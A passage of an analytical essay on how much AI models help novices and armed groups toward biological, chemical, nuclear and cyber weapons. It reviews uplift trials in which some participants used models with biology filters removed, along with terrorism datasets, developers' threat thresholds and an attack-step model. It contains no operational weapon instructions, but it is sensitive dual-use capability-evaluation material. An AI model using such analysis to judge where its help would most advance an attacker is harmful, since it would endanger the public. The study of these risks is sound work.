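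Active Site gave 77 of the 153 participants AI and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them a protocol. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

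The trial's main measure was whether people completed all three of the tasks, out of five, that formed the core of the process. It found no sign that AI helped. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76 percent of the time.

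The trial could easily have missed a benefit, though, because only nine people finished. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the completion rate would have been 6.5 percent with AI and 5.3 percent without. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or increasing it to more than double.

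The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one they had planned for.

Many other experts also expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, although they knew the work best. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of good predictions, were the most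 accurate.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are sequential, so a person who starts well is counted again at each later step.

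After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped these beginners a little, but the trial doesn't show that it helped them finish the whole series of tasks.

More than half of the control group, who had neither AI nor a teacher, learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports the SecureBio estimate that beginners can pick up basic techniques within weeks. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Some of the tacit knowledge that a sponsor's instructors provide may therefore be available on video, with or without AI.

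### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects the public from beginners with chatbots, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published by SecureBio and RAND in November, provides much of the evidence that the second view needed. The researchers compared the participants' chat logs with their laboratory notebooks.

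They focused on the one task in which the AI group had done slightly worse than the control group. Participants had to make some choices at a computer before doing the work by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, but only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task. It looked as though most had failed because they lacked practical skill.

The notebooks were evidence against this. Many of the 56 people had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one in the laboratory. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and respond better to poorly written questions.

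Many of the beginners in the trial followed a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out, so the trial did not prove that a lack of tacit knowledge had stopped them. Their trouble better fits another of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's arguments, that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong.

Of the 29 people whose approach could have worked, 17 still failed, so the reanalysis does not show that practical skill is unimportant. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case fewer than 41 percent of the others would have succeeded even with better advice.

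Better advice might have raised the AI group's success rate on this task to about 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the control group. This generous estimate assumes that all 60 people who got far enough to request materials used a workable approach and that 41 percent of them succeeded, or about 25 of the group's 77 members. The gain would be substantial, but only on one task. Just 18 percent of the AI group succeeded at another of the three core tasks, so most people would still not have finished the whole sequence.

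SecureBio's researchers had argued a month earlier that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so the reanalysis supports a view they already held. But it relies on what participants wrote down at the time, which is better evidence than the original count of requests. The comparison with 2026 models is weaker because it measures the quality of their advice, not what beginners did with it. The 2025 models had also done very well on written tests before the trial. Only another laboratory trial can show how much the improvement matters.

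### Clearer gains on paper

In a smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, people with AI did somewhat better than those without it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make common bacteria produce a protein. Five could use an older model, ChatGPT o1, as well as the internet. Three of these five succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded.

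Even the gap on the first attempt could easily be due to chance. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26 percent of the time. The final chemical test confirmed the protein for only three people with AI and two without it. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, which an attacker working alone would not get.

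Romero-Severson and colleagues present their work as a pilot and think that watching how people use AI is as valuable as counting successes. In early sessions, the team tested a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. Volunteers found it distracting, and it often gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Volunteers did better with written answers, though some were so long that they slowed people down.

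AI made a much clearer difference when beginners worked at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI.

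Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts were at a disadvantage, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, so some participants were probably overruling good answers or asking poor questions. This may also have happened in the Active Site trial, where people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

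On one long task, AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the most important scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's value to a beginner is in finding and explaining the right document, and a sponsor could provide that document. But the task had other problems, including missing instructions and refusals by some models, that might explain the result instead.

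Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those with AI were more confident than the others, and their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better, but they still scored only about 45 percent when they felt completely certain. A researcher can correct a wrong answer on a test, but someone working in secret might spend months on one, as Aum's leaders did with products that their own tests had shown to be useless.

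Trained scientists have also done better with AI, at least on written tasks. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefense to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. They had 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

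The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic says their protocols were significantly better than those of the six who had only the internet. Ten others used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 6.6. But people using a still older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in a previous trial, in which they could spread their work over more days. Because the groups were small and the conditions changed, the difference between two models' averages may be weak evidence of which model is more useful.

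Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic notes that experts would find even a perfect protocol difficult to carry out. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. Their training evidently didn't help them catch many of the model's mistakes.

| Trial | Participants | Work | With AI | With internet only |
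|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | Laboratory task | 4 of 5 finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Questions and computer tasks | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% |
| Anthropic | 18 trained biologists | Written protocol | 4.3 critical failures on average | Significantly worse protocols |

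The two trials with clear gains both ended with written or computer work. This doesn't establish that AI can't help with hands-on work, because the trials also differed in their models, participants and measures of success, and the reanalysis shows that some of the laboratory failures began with poor advice. A group that used AI well might gain in both kinds of work, but only the gains in written and computer work are well established.

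### Newer models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos for biomedical research. In the exercise with the most detailed biology results, teams used Mythos 5.2 to write scientific reports on two scenarios.

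*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, quotes the main findings. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report from this or any earlier model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

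These figures suggest that the model saves time, but they are estimates and opinions, and the quoted results include no comparison with people who worked without AI. Opinions about AI can be misleading. During Active Site's trial, people who used AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The feasibility scores are more informative, and suggest that Mythos 5.2 helped the teams produce elaborate plans quickly but not workable ones. The system card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

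An exercise with Mythos Preview had a similar result. Ten trained biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. Anthropic reports that specialists, however, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. If so, the model could not yet replace the kind of expert a state could send to an armed group, even for planning alone.

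New models come out faster than trials can test them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI and helped run the Active Site trial, reports that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, with quicker written tests for each new model in between. Even on that schedule, laboratory results would often be for models that were no longer the best available.

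Forecasters initially expected newer models to make little difference. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared. After overestimating the 2025 models, they may now be underestimating newer ones.

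### What the trials leave out

None of these trials compared AI with a human teacher, so they can't show whether AI could replace a sponsor's instructors. Adding a third group that works beside an experienced scientist would allow that comparison. If that group succeeded far more often than the group with AI, the difference would roughly measure what a state can still offer.

The laboratory trials also gave participants much of what a sponsor would. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, so participants didn't have to obtain them or set up a laboratory. It also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether a participant could have set up a working laboratory or completed a full project independently, both of which an unsponsored group would have to do.

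The participants worked openly in a supervised laboratory, with safety officers watching, and could ask for what they needed. A violent group has to hide its work, and fear of the police repeatedly interrupted Aum's programs. A trial could make participants work with fewer people or less equipment, but it couldn't reproduce the fear of arrest.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the five years at Stepnogorsk. With more time, the AI group might have pulled ahead, since it had got further through most of the steps, or the control group might have caught up. Participants also couldn't study at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend every evening asking questions and looking up answers. METR suspects that trials may underestimate how much AI helps because many people take time to learn how to use it. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture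 of their work.

Active Site's participants each had to do every task alone, but an armed group can also divide the work, so it needs only one person who can do each part. Suppose five beginners each attempted all three core tasks at the trial's success rates, and the team needed one success on each task. If their results were independent, the team would succeed about 29 percent of the time with the internet alone and about 36 percent with AI. In this example, adding four people raises the chance of success far more than adding AI does.

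Those percentages are almost certainly too high. Five people who ask the same model may all get the same wrong answer, and someone still has to combine their work, which took years at Stepnogorsk even with professionals. The example still shows why a trial of individuals can't establish what a group could do. Romero-Severson and colleagues isolated their volunteers because their concern was lone attackers, and they say AI's effect on groups also needs to be studied.

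The trials with experts ended with written work, so they didn't test whether AI helps experts carry out laboratory work. METR considers it essential to test whether AI helps expert teams, but says such tests are much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new. A trained scientist with a laboratory might gain more from AI than any beginner, but the trials so far offer little evidence on how much more.

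A trial also cannot measure how many people want to commit mass murder. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent before respondents saw Active Site's results and 0.2 percent afterward. Respondents thought the risk would roughly double if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to complete the core tasks. They evidently believed that much of the risk depends on things other than a beginner's laboratory skill.

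AI could also affect intent by making a difficult project seem possible. In the Active Site trial, more people started the tasks with AI than without it, but slightly fewer completed the core sequence. Starting a harmless task for pay is very different from deciding to kill people. But if AI has the same effect on would-be attackers, the number of attempts could rise before the chance of success does.

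## How the cases compare, by what a state supplied and by type of weapon

Each cell in the table shows where a group got what it had, and "restraint" covers limits a state imposed. The row on the anthrax letters assumes the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent them.

| Case | Knowledge | Hands-on skill | Materials | Money | Territory | Restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Own scientists, perhaps plans bought from a Russian official | Good in chemistry, poor in biology | Made its own weapons | Followers and businesses | Own sites, with little police interference | None | 22 killed with a nerve agent; biological attacks failed |
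| Al-Qaeda | Recruits and general advice from a retired Pakistani engineer | A few trained specialists | Little for a CBRN weapon; hijacked airliners | Own funds | Taliban shelter | Little | No mass-casualty CBRN weapon; nearly 3,000 killed on September 11 |
| Anthrax letters | Government job | Government job | Government laboratory | Little needed | Government laboratory | Not enough to prevent the attack | 5 killed |
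| Islamic State | Recruits, some from Iraqi state programs | Many workers, few experts | Seized or bought | Taxes | Captured | None | Dozens of chemical attacks with few deaths; many drone attacks |
| IRA | Own members and Libya | Own members and Libyan training | Libyan weapons | Partly Libya | Little | No known CBRN weapons from Libya | Long conventional campaign |
| Hezbollah and the Houthis | Iranian designs | Iranian training, which Hezbollah passed on | Iranian weapons and parts, captured stocks | Partly Iran | Own areas of Lebanon and Yemen | No known CBRN weapons from Iran | Large missile and drone forces |
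| Boko Haram | Islamic State trainers and AI | Islamic State trainers and practice | Captured from the Nigerian army | Some help from the Islamic State | Held against a weak state | None | Conventional attacks; AI's effect unmeasured |

Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State made the most serious attempts to build mass-casualty weapons, and none had a sponsor that controlled it. The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda but failed to prevent an attack that led to their own overthrow. The IRA, Hezbollah and the Houthis had sponsors, and no public evidence shows that any of them ran a comparable program. In these cases, at least, the groups that wanted such weapons were mostly ones that no state could restrain.

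The best-armed groups mostly had sponsors. Iran gave the Houthis long-range missiles, and Libya gave the IRA far more explosives than the group had used even years later. The Islamic State had no sponsor, but it seized its laboratories and factories from Iraq. All of these groups relied on things a state had built or bought to become so well armed. Yet al-Qaeda carried out by far the deadliest attack in the table without any state's weapons.

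Only the anthrax sender had a state's training, materials and laboratory without having to follow the state's wishes. The sponsored groups got resources but had to consider their patron's wishes, while the independent groups could do as they liked but lacked something important. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, explains their CBRN programs by leadership, materials and technical capability, and attributes the programs' failure mainly to the last two. AI appears in only one row of the table, as a source of knowledge for Boko Haram.

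Sponsorship may not explain the pattern, because the groups also had different aims. Aum expected the apocalypse and al-Qaeda wanted to kill thousands of Americans, whereas the IRA needed the support of people in Northern Ireland. States may also avoid backing groups that want to commit mass murder, in which case a group's aims partly explain why it has no sponsor. Seven well-known cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

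### What larger datasets show about sponsorship

According to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism*, many people in the 1990s thought mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons were inevitable and imminent, partly because some newer groups were free of the restraints that came with state sponsorship.

START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, has collected the cases since 1990. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced START's POICN database, which contained 517 events up to 2017, including plots and attempts to get materials as well as attacks. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes an updated START database with 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, which killed at least 546 people over 35 years, while the September 11 attacks killed more than five times as many.

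The attacks came in three main bursts, from Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. None of these groups had a controlling sponsor, which fits the pattern in the table. At least 43 percent of all the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. Binder points out that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work than terrorist groups. START also considers a group more likely to develop a weapon itself, or to attack a nuclear, chemical or biological facility, than to be given a weapon by a state.

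Binder does not divide the events by sponsorship, but three statistical studies test its effect. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, compared groups that had pursued CBRN weapons with those that had not. Groups with alliances were more likely to pursue them, as were groups based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong links to the rest of the world. START's *Terrorist Groups and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a summary of the project, reports no significant relationship between state sponsorship and the pursuit of CBRN weapons.

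Sponsors could still matter despite that result. A sponsor can give a group both more ability to pursue such weapons and more reason not to, and the two effects could cancel out. The alliance finding is also a reminder that groups can get help from each other as well as from states, as Boko Haram did when the Islamic State trained it.

A later study, *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), followed 580 armed groups year by year from 1998 to 2007 and examined seeking a weapon separately from using one. In 59 cases a group sought a chemical weapon in a given year, and in 15 of these it used or tried to use one. State sponsorship had no significant effect on whether groups sought chemical weapons. But among the 59 cases, groups with a state sponsor were about 45 percentage points less likely to use or try to use one.

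Ackerman and colleagues, like Lieber and Press, think sponsors fear that other countries will hold them responsible. They suggest that a state may be unable to stop a group from starting a plot or looking for materials, but has more influence over what the group does with a weapon once it has one. In their related work, sponsored groups were more likely than others to kill someone but less likely to kill on a large scale.

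The researchers call the 45-point estimate provisional. They tested 12 factors at once on only 15 uses or attempted uses, so a few cases could have changed the result a great deal. They also counted all state support the same way, whether a government sent some money or ran the group. Even a real difference wouldn't prove that a sponsor had forbidden chemical weapons, because a well-armed sponsored group may have had less need for one. For biological weapons, the study had only 13 cases of pursuit and one of attempted use, too few to say much.

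*Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) examined 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons, perhaps because both kinds of attack break taboos and attract attention. State sponsorship increased the chance of pursuit or use by less than 1 percent in one version of the analysis and had no significant effect in the other.

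The three studies therefore provide little evidence that groups without sponsors are more likely to want CBRN weapons, and some evidence that sponsors discourage groups from using them. But the studies share authors and much of their data, so they are not independent.

### Missing cases

The 2014 and 2023 studies both use data that start in 1998 and end by 2012, so they leave out Aum's sarin attacks and all of the Islamic State's use of mustard gas. Those two groups probably ran the most advanced chemical programs of any non-state group. Their absence may also explain why neither study found that holding territory made a group more likely to seek chemical or other CBRN weapons, even though capturing Mosul seems to have mattered a great deal to the Islamic State's program.

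A study of groups also misses people who act alone. *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, which uses a different database, found that acting alone was one of the strongest predictors of pursuing CBRN weapons. Most individuals have no sponsor, so leaving them out could make sponsorship look less important than it is. The same study found that Islamist ideology was a strong predictor, while in 2012 Asal and colleagues had found no significant effect of religious ideology. The results evidently depend a lot on which cases researchers count.

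START relies on public sources, so it can't count a program that stayed secret. The United States accounts for 21 percent of its events, more than any other country. Binder attributes a similar imbalance in START's data on individual attackers to the openness of American courts. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two in all the other years since 1990. Researchers are probably least likely to see a well-run program that a state protects, which could make sponsored groups look more restrained than they are.

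Failed attacks also leave more evidence than abandoned plans. START knows of only 32 abandoned plots, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder suspects that some successful conventional attackers had first considered CBRN weapons without anyone finding out. Such cases would be very useful for judging AI's effect, because a model's advice could matter most to people who would otherwise have given up, but police are unlikely to learn about them.

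The data end too early to show much about AI. The last year in which START recorded more than ten events was 2017, and all the attacks it recorded after 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. This is some evidence that the first chatbots did not set off a wave of attacks. But START finished collecting data in June 2024, when the Islamic State was still training Boko Haram's leaders, and today's models are much more capable.

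### Which weapons still depend on a state

How much an armed group depends on a state varies greatly by weapon. Harmouch (2026) argues that three factors are eroding the technical barriers that once kept weapons of mass destruction in the hands of states, and that armed groups now face a far more permissive environment. Bajema and Zarka (2025) are more cautious in *Revolution or Evolution?*. After a year of surveying and interviewing experts on how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years, they concluded that AI had not yet brought about a revolution. Their evidence is expert opinion from before the latest models, but they usefully distinguish between making an existing program more efficient and letting new groups start one.

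**Nuclear weapons** depend on states the most. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Profit-Minded Suppliers* says the critical obstacle is getting the nuclear material, which states control, rather than designing the warhead. Bajema and Zarka sum up AI's likely contribution as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning it would mostly help countries that already have a nuclear program.

A group can build **long-range missiles** from commercial parts, as the Houthis did, but it also needs a working design, a way to collect the parts, and land where it can test and launch. Judging by the guidance software in the Yemen case, AI could replace some of the engineers a sponsor like Iran provides before it replaced the rest of that support.

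**Biological weapons** are the hardest to classify. Universities and companies employ far more biologists than weapons programs do, so states have no monopoly on the skills or equipment. Yet only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in START's data involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Binder found that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. Few people have succeeded, but that doesn't show that a government's help was necessary.

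If skill is the main barrier, AI could change the biological threat more than the nuclear one. So far, the evidence, including the trials, suggests that AI helps mostly with work done on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with problems, while an organized group can combine that help with its members' skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they start with more, but even a small improvement could matter more in a well-equipped laboratory.

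**Chemical weapons** depend less on a state, because Aum and the Islamic State both made their own. Small attacks require even less support. START's data on individuals include 12 people whose CBRN attacks each killed at least five people, 203 in all. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. They evidently didn't need a sponsor or help from AI. But no non-state actor has killed thousands of people with a chemical weapon. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to bring only "Incremental Gains" in this field.

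**Small drones** require almost no state support, because anyone can buy one. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. That growth came before reports of cartel members training in Ukraine. AI may make drones easier to use or harder to stop, but the groups were already adopting them quickly. So far, drones have mostly helped armed groups fight and smuggle rather than kill thousands of people at once. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb still accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks over the past decade.

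### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks depend least on anything that only a state has, because they need few materials. States can still pay large teams to work for years and can collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, but these secrets can leak. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England, used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments blamed another state, North Korea. But a leaked tool, unlike a stolen missile, can be used repeatedly, and criminals can copy it as easily as a state can.

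Criminals have already used AI to do work that once took a team. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. The hacking campaigns in its 2026 report followed the same pattern. These cases are the best evidence so far of AI replacing most of what a state gives an attacker, although Anthropic knows less about what the attackers could have done without its model than about what they did with it.

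These campaigns were a serious crime problem, but there is no public evidence that any of them caused mass deaths. Cyberattacks can kill indirectly. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later said that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attack disrupted care for thousands of people, but staff could postpone operations, send patients elsewhere and work on paper. An attack would have to overwhelm such backups to kill on a large scale, and a hacker's skill with software only partly indicates whether it would.

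Motive matters too, because most criminals want money, and a mass killing would bring much more police attention without necessarily bringing more money. Terrorists might want the deaths, but Glazzard and colleagues noted that they have carried out no confirmed destructive cyberattack. The people with the most practice at using AI for hacking therefore seem to have little interest in mass harm, and terrorist groups have shown little sign of acquiring that practice. This could change quickly if a terrorist group recruited or paid an experienced criminal, which would not require a state's permission.

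## Which attackers AI companies and governments plan for

Safeguards that would stop a beginner from making a weapon might do little to stop a trained scientist or a government laboratory. Most large AI developers have published policies on how dangerous a model can become before they restrict it, and many of these policies describe the attackers the developer is planning for. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected these descriptions from twelve developers' policies as of April 21, 2026. Companies revise their policies often, so some of the wording may have changed.

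### Novices, expert teams and state programs

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Google DeepMind has a single threshold.

| Policy | Attacker in the lower or only threshold | Attacker in the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" |
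| OpenAI, April 2025 | "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | "an expert" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None |

In these policies, companies promise to apply safeguards they chose in advance if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that crosses the lower threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the higher threshold needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's policy calls for reviewing the safeguards before general release and protecting the model against theft. Anthropic designed its biology filters mainly for the danger in its lower threshold. A company can also withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability.

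Anthropic has also described the more capable attacker in different ways. In February 2026 it said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The team in its April policy could belong to a state or to a group like Aum, which had money and trained chemists but no known sponsor. The newer wording is better because a company that watched only for state programs could overlook such a group.

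Google DeepMind assumes in its policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be as good at stealing models as organized cybercriminals are. This is reasonable for a group acting alone, but a state's hackers could steal the model and give it to a group the state supports. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy, so it would be relying on the state's usual reasons for restraint to prevent misuse.

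Most of the policies are vague about what an attacker can do. Zhang finds that few explain what makes someone an expert or well resourced. Magic, a small AI company, is unusually precise. In its policy on cyberattacks, it describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker.

### Six attributes of an attacker

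Zhang proposes that before developers test a model, they describe the attacker's skill with AI, knowledge of the weapon's field, organization, facilities, money and time. Each of these six attributes has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to more than $10 million, and organization runs from a few people who share all the work to an institution of at least 100 people that keeps its knowledge when members leave. These descriptions would make it clear when two companies that seem to disagree about a model's danger have only assumed different attackers.

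The method also shows how unusual some attackers are. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he would rate lowest for organization because he acted alone, but near the top for knowledge, with access to a government laboratory. Words like "novice" or "well-resourced group" don't describe him. The beginners in the Active Site trial had little practical skill but a fully equipped laboratory, a combination few real attackers would have.

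Sponsorship is not one of the six attributes. Zhang deliberately describes what attackers have without saying who they are or whom they work for. That makes sense for testing a model, because a laboratory is equally useful whoever paid for it. It is less helpful for policy, because two groups with the same resources can differ greatly if only one has a patron that other governments can threaten.

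The longest time category also begins at only six months, so it would include both a group with seven months to work and the Soviet scientists who spent five years at Stepnogorsk. No attribute directly covers police pressure, which strongly affected how much Aum could achieve with its money and time.

### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, warned about less sophisticated attackers in his annual speech on October 13, 2026. His greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported that he said this had not happened yet, but worried that AI could make "comparatively low sophistication actors"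 more capable unless governments set effective limits.

*AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum said he was "not easy to alarm" after 30 years in MI5. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, meant to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre draws on Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and on other agencies.

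The evidence he gave in public was about more ordinary plots, in which MI5 had caught potential attackers trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods. This fits what researchers have found in other countries, but it doesn't show that anyone has come closer to a biological weapon. MI5 may have secret information about this, but its concern could also come from watching models improve. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models had exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. The models still struggled to complete a biological design task from start to finish, and the institute cautioned that its results might not apply to real work.

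### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

McCallum and the companies' lower thresholds focus on people with limited skills, while many biosecurity experts worry more about trained scientists. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a model in 2020 that helps to compare them, in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* They treat an attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker has to pass. For attackers of one kind, the calculation is:

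expected successes = number of attackers × (chance of passing each step)^number of steps

Sandberg and Nelson assume that weak attackers far outnumber strong ones, and that the chance of passing each step of an attack is low for the weakest attackers, rises quickly in the middle and levels off near the top. They find that when an attack has many steps, a successful attacker is likely to be a strong one. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source of a successful attack.

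Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices each have a 0.2 chance of passing any step of an attack, while ten expert teams each have a 0.8 chance. If the attack has two steps, about 40 novices and six teams can be expected to succeed. With six steps, the expected number of successes falls to 0.064 for the novices but only to 2.6 for the teams. Each added step reduces the novices' expected successes by a larger proportion, so their greater numbers soon stop making up for their lower chance of passing each step.

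In the table, AI help with a step raises a novice's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4 and a team's from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Invented six-step attack | Expected successes by 1,000 novices | Expected successes by ten expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.064 | 2.6 |
| AI helps with three steps | 0.51 | 3.7 |
| AI helps with all six | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| AI makes three steps certain | 8 | 5.1 |

When AI helps with three steps, the novices become eight times as likely to succeed, while the teams' chances rise by about 40 percent. But the teams account for more of the additional expected successes, 1.1 compared with about 0.45 for the novices. So people who say that novices gain most and people who say that AI makes experts more dangerous could both be right.

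The trials published so far look most like the second row, because AI's clearest gains are in written and computer work. But the last row shows that novices could overtake the experts even if AI never helped with hands-on work, as long as it made the other steps so easy that they no longer stopped anyone.

A single very hard step would prevent this. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. If novices had a one-in-1,000 chance at one of the three remaining steps, their figure in the last row would drop from 8 to 0.04. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks inexperienced people will meet a step they can't pass, while the SecureBio scientists think the simplest route avoids such a step.

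The example also depends on invented numbers of attackers, and nobody knows how many novices would try. If there were 100 novices instead of 1,000, every figure in the novice column would be a tenth as large. The example counts successes rather than deaths, and expert teams that succeeded could probably cause more harm than novices who did. Like the earlier example of expected harm, it assumes that an attacker's chances at each step are independent of whether they passed the one before.

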